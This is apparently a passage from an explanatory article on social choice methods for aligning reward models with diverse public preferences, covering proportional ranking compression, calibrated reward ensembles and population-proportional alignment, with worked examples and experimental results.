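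For PSC, a ranking can be treated as a route that starts from the empty set and adds one candidate at a time. The ranking abc passes through {a} and {a,b} on its way to {a,b,c}. Each voter sends k/n units of flow along their route. The flow through each set is then at least the number of outputs that PSC requires to pass through it. Because these minimums are whole numbers, a standard theorem guarantees that some whole-number flow of the same size also meets them. That flow splits into k routes, which are the outputs.

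Choosing the routes one at a time can fail. Suppose six voters have the rankings abdc, abcd, dcab, cdab, cbad and dbac, and we want three outputs. The rankings abdc and cdab look like good choices, since a full quota of voters passes through every set on their routes. But the third output would then have to start with d and also have a, b and c as its top three, which is impossible. The outputs abcd, cdab and dbac satisfy PSC.

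### When pairwise proportionality is impossible

Pairwise proportionality is the most useful requirement for a jury that votes between two answers. If a jury of nine reward models met it, any preference shared by at least five-ninths of the public would win the vote. However, the requirement is impossible to meet for some profiles of public preferences.

The paper's smallest construction has four voters, two outputs and 24 candidates. A preference that all four voters share must appear in both outputs, and one that two voters share must appear in at least one. The candidates form four rings of six. Within each ring, number them 1 to 6:

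- All four voters prefer 2 to 3, 4 to 5 and 6 to 1.
- The voters split two to two on 1 against 2, on 3 against 4 and on 5 against 6.
- All four voters prefer every even-numbered candidate in a ring to every odd-numbered candidate in the next ring, with the first ring following the fourth.

Suppose one output ranks 2 above 1, 4 above 3 and 6 above 5 in some ring. The other output must then rank 1 above 2, 3 above 4 and 5 above 6. Combined with the unanimous preferences, this ranks 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and so on up to 6 above 1, which is an impossible cycle. So in every ring, each output must rank some odd candidate above the even candidate that follows it.

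But no output can do this in all four rings. It would have to place its odd candidate in the first ring above an even one in the same ring, that even one above the odd one in the second ring, and so on around the four rings until the first candidate was above itself.

Four consistent voters can produce this profile. Each voter puts the even candidates of one ring at the top and its odd candidates at the bottom. In between, the voter lists the other three rings one after another, starting each ring at a different even number.

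Similar profiles exist whenever there are at least two outputs and at least two more voters than outputs. They may be rare when there are few candidates, since an exhaustive search with four voters and two outputs found no failure with up to seven candidates. A weaker version of the requirement, which applies only to groups twice as large, can always be met, but this is unhelpful because a developer can meet it by giving half the seats to any ranking and the other half to its reverse.

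### Building the outputs from the ends of a line

If the voters' rankings are single-peaked, meaning they all fit one line of candidates, a computer can always find outputs that satisfy all three requirements and fit the same line.

The paper's algorithm amounts to filling each output ranking from last place upwards by repeatedly comparing the candidates at the two ends of the line. For the d-th ranking, the right-hand candidate goes last if at least d quotas of voters prefer the left-hand one; otherwise, the left-hand candidate goes last. The algorithm then removes the candidate it has just placed and repeats the comparison on the shorter line.

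Suppose a to f are six answers to a borderline request, ordered from most permissive to most cautious. Four voters rank them cdbeaf, cdebfa, dcbefa and dcebaf, and there are two outputs. When two answers are compared, the more permissive one needs two supporters to win for output 1 and all four for output 2.

| Place | Output 1: ends and support for the left one | Goes here | Output 2: ends and support for the left one | Goes here |
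|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | a and f, 2 | f | a and f, 2 | a |
| 5th | a and e, 0 | a | b and f, 4 | f |
| 4th | b and e, 2 | e | b and e, 2 | b |
| 3rd | b and d, 0 | b | c and e, 4 | e |
| 2nd | c and d, 2 | d | c and d, 2 | c |
| 1st | – | c | – | d |

The outputs are cdbeaf and dcebfa.

Comparing the two ends is enough because preferences are single-peaked. If a voter prefers the left end to some candidate further in, the voter's favourite is to the left of that candidate, so the voter also prefers that candidate to the right end. Therefore, if fewer than d quotas of voters prefer the left end to the right end, fewer than d quotas prefer it to any other remaining candidate, and it can safely go last. If at least d quotas prefer the left end, at most k − d prefer the right end, and by the same reasoning the right end can go last.

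As a result, whenever t quotas of voters prefer a candidate to one further right, the first t outputs respect that preference. The last t outputs do the same when t quotas prefer the candidate further right. This gives pairwise proportionality, and a longer counting argument proves the other two requirements.

### A ranking that nobody holds

No voter in the example has the ranking dcebfa, and no pair of the voters' own rankings would satisfy any of the three requirements. The voters disagree on three choices: whether c or d comes first, whether b or e comes third, and whether a or f comes fifth. Each choice splits them two to two, so the two output rankings must differ on all three. But any two of the four voters agree on exactly one of these choices.

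So a developer who uses only real raters may be unable to get a proportional panel, even when opinions lie on a line. Reward models avoid this problem because a developer can train one to produce a ranking that nobody holds. But the ranking dcebfa combines opinions in a way that no actual person does, so nobody can explain or defend the combination. It also has a weaker claim to authority, in Coyne's sense, than a rater who represents other people. A slightly larger panel may be a better solution, since any three of the four voters would satisfy all three requirements.

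Real rankings work better on single-crossing profiles, where the voters rather than the candidates form a line. Halpern and colleagues take every (n/k)th voter along it, rounding up. Voters who share a preference between two candidates are consecutive on this line, so t quotas of them always include at least t of the chosen voters. The same holds for voters who share a top set, so the outputs satisfy both pairwise proportionality and PSC. In the earlier profile with three voters each for abcde, cbdae and edcba, this method returns one copy of each ranking.

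Real rankings still cannot always achieve positional proportionality on these profiles. The paper's counterexample has 14 candidates, including one that the first and third voters rank in their top two but the second voter does not.

### Matching the public on average

A developer may not need every comparison to be correct. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of reward models, called an *ensemble*, with weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the models that score one answer higher have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer that answer. The paper measures error as the average squared difference between this weight and this share.

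This error can be small for any population. If a developer picks k raters at random and builds a reward model to match each one, the expected squared error on a pair with share p is p(1−p)/k, as in an opinion poll. This is at most 1/(4k), so some set of k raters does at least that well. With eight models, the bound corresponds to a typical error of about 18 percentage points. However, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exactly known shares.

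The researchers therefore train the models one at a time. The first learns to match the share of raters who chose each option in a pair, and each later model learns to correct the remaining error. The researchers readjust the weights after adding each model. The method doesn't require knowing who made which choice, but it requires several people's choices on the same pair.

They trained eight models based on Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets of 3,217 to 263,256 pairs. The raters were people in three datasets and ten other reward models in the largest, PersonalLLM. On prompts held back for testing, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve by always siding with the majority. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

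That benchmark is easy to beat when raters disagree a lot. A single reward model assigns all the weight to one answer, while a model and its exact opposite, equally weighted, always give a 50-50 split. This uninformative pair has a lower mean squared error than the best single model whenever the average majority is below 75 per cent. The average majority was 63 per cent in the MultiPref dataset and 74 per cent in HelpSteer2, so an ensemble could beat the benchmark on both without capturing anything about the raters' opinions. The results for PersonalLLM and a set of Reddit summaries are more informative because their average majorities were 76 and 84 per cent.

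The models in each ensemble ranked answers differently. But on a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the top answers of five models varied in tone and emphasis while all staying neutral. It is therefore unclear whether such an ensemble would represent openly opposed camps.

Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove *outliers*, models that disagree with the public far more than necessary, without losing much calibration. Removing outliers could remove a minority's only representative. Suppose 90 per cent of people hold one ranking and 10 per cent hold the reverse. The minority's model disagrees with a random person nine times as often as the majority's model does. A developer who excluded models with more than five times the lowest possible disagreement would leave the minority without a model.

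If a calibrated ensemble chooses between two answers by weighted majority, it always picks the majority's answer, as a good single model would. The minority's models make a difference if the developer instead shows users several answers, lets them choose a model, or picks a model at random for each request.

### Answers in proportion to first choices

An ensemble can match every pairwise share and still leave out some people's favourites. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two populations. In the first, a third of people have each of the rankings abc, bac and cab. In the second, two-thirds have abc and one-third have cba. In both, two-thirds prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, so an ensemble with weights of 2/3 on abc and 1/3 on cba is perfectly calibrated to either population. But b is the favourite of a third of the first population, and no model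 in the ensemble ranks b first.

Kim and colleagues train a single model that gives different answers with different probabilities. Their objective, *population-proportional alignment*, is to make each answer's probability close to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise data set upper limits on these shares but don't determine them. People whose favourite is b will choose b in every comparison, so their share can't exceed b's lowest support in any comparison. In the example, the limits are 2/3 for a and 1/3 each for b and c. The method makes the probabilities proportional to these limits, which gives 50, 25 and 25 per cent. In both populations, every group then gets at least three-quarters of its proportional share.

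If every comparison among ten answers is tied, the data don't distinguish between them, and no method can do better than give each answer a probability of 10 per cent. Yet half the population might have the same favourite, and this group would then get only a fifth of its 50 per cent share.

The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. In the table, the win rate is how often people prefer the result to a random film or to the original model's answer. The last column shows what fraction of its proportional share the worst-served group received.

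| Test | Method | Win rate | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional | 60% | 0.49 |
| Films | RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional | 62% | 0.09 |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | Proportional | 76% | 0.14 |
| Level of expertise | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
| Friendly or unfriendly style | Proportional | 84% | 0.50 |
| Friendly or unfriendly style | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |

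In the film results, pleasing the average person clearly trades off against giving each group its share. A setting in the method controls the balance between them. At an intermediate setting, a group that misreported its preferences gained less than 0.1 percentage points of probability on average, compared with about 6 under RLHF.

The evidence for language models is weaker. The colour preferences came from simulated people, and GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons for the last two tests. Even with the proportional method, the worst-served group in the colour test got only 9 per cent of its share.

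### From sparse comparisons to full rankings

Ranking compression needs the most data of the three approaches, because everyone has to rank the same complete list. Most training data consist of single choices between two answers, and different people usually see different pairs. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey of alignment and social choice that one comparison per person isn't enough to tell a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split into strongly opposed camps.

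According to the survey, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the whole mix of preferences, given certain assumptions about their structure. The two populations above show why a second comparison helps. If the developer asks each person to compare b with a and b with c, a third of the first population will choose b both times, but nobody in the second will. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can provide similar information.

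Knowing the order of the answers on the line would also help. When preferences are single-peaked, the people who prefer an answer to its right-hand neighbour are exactly those whose favourite is that answer or one further left. The pairwise shares therefore determine how many people favour each answer. The two populations in the example have the same pairwise shares, but the first is single-peaked on the order c, a, b and the second on a, b, c.

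The compression algorithm for single-peaked profiles also uses only pairwise shares. With six answers there are 15 pairs, and different people could judge each pair. The developer would still need good reason to believe that opinions fit the assumed line, because it may not be possible to detect a poor fit from the shares alone.

OpenAI's 2025 consultation, in which each participant ranked four answers per prompt, came closer to providing the data that compression needs. But compression produces k rankings for each prompt, while a reward model has to score answers to every prompt, including new ones. The developer would therefore have to match rankings across prompts. If the answers to every prompt ran from permissive to cautious, one reward model could learn from the first output ranking for each prompt, another from the second, and so on. Nobody appears to have tested whether reward models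 trained this way would keep the proportionality of the rankings.
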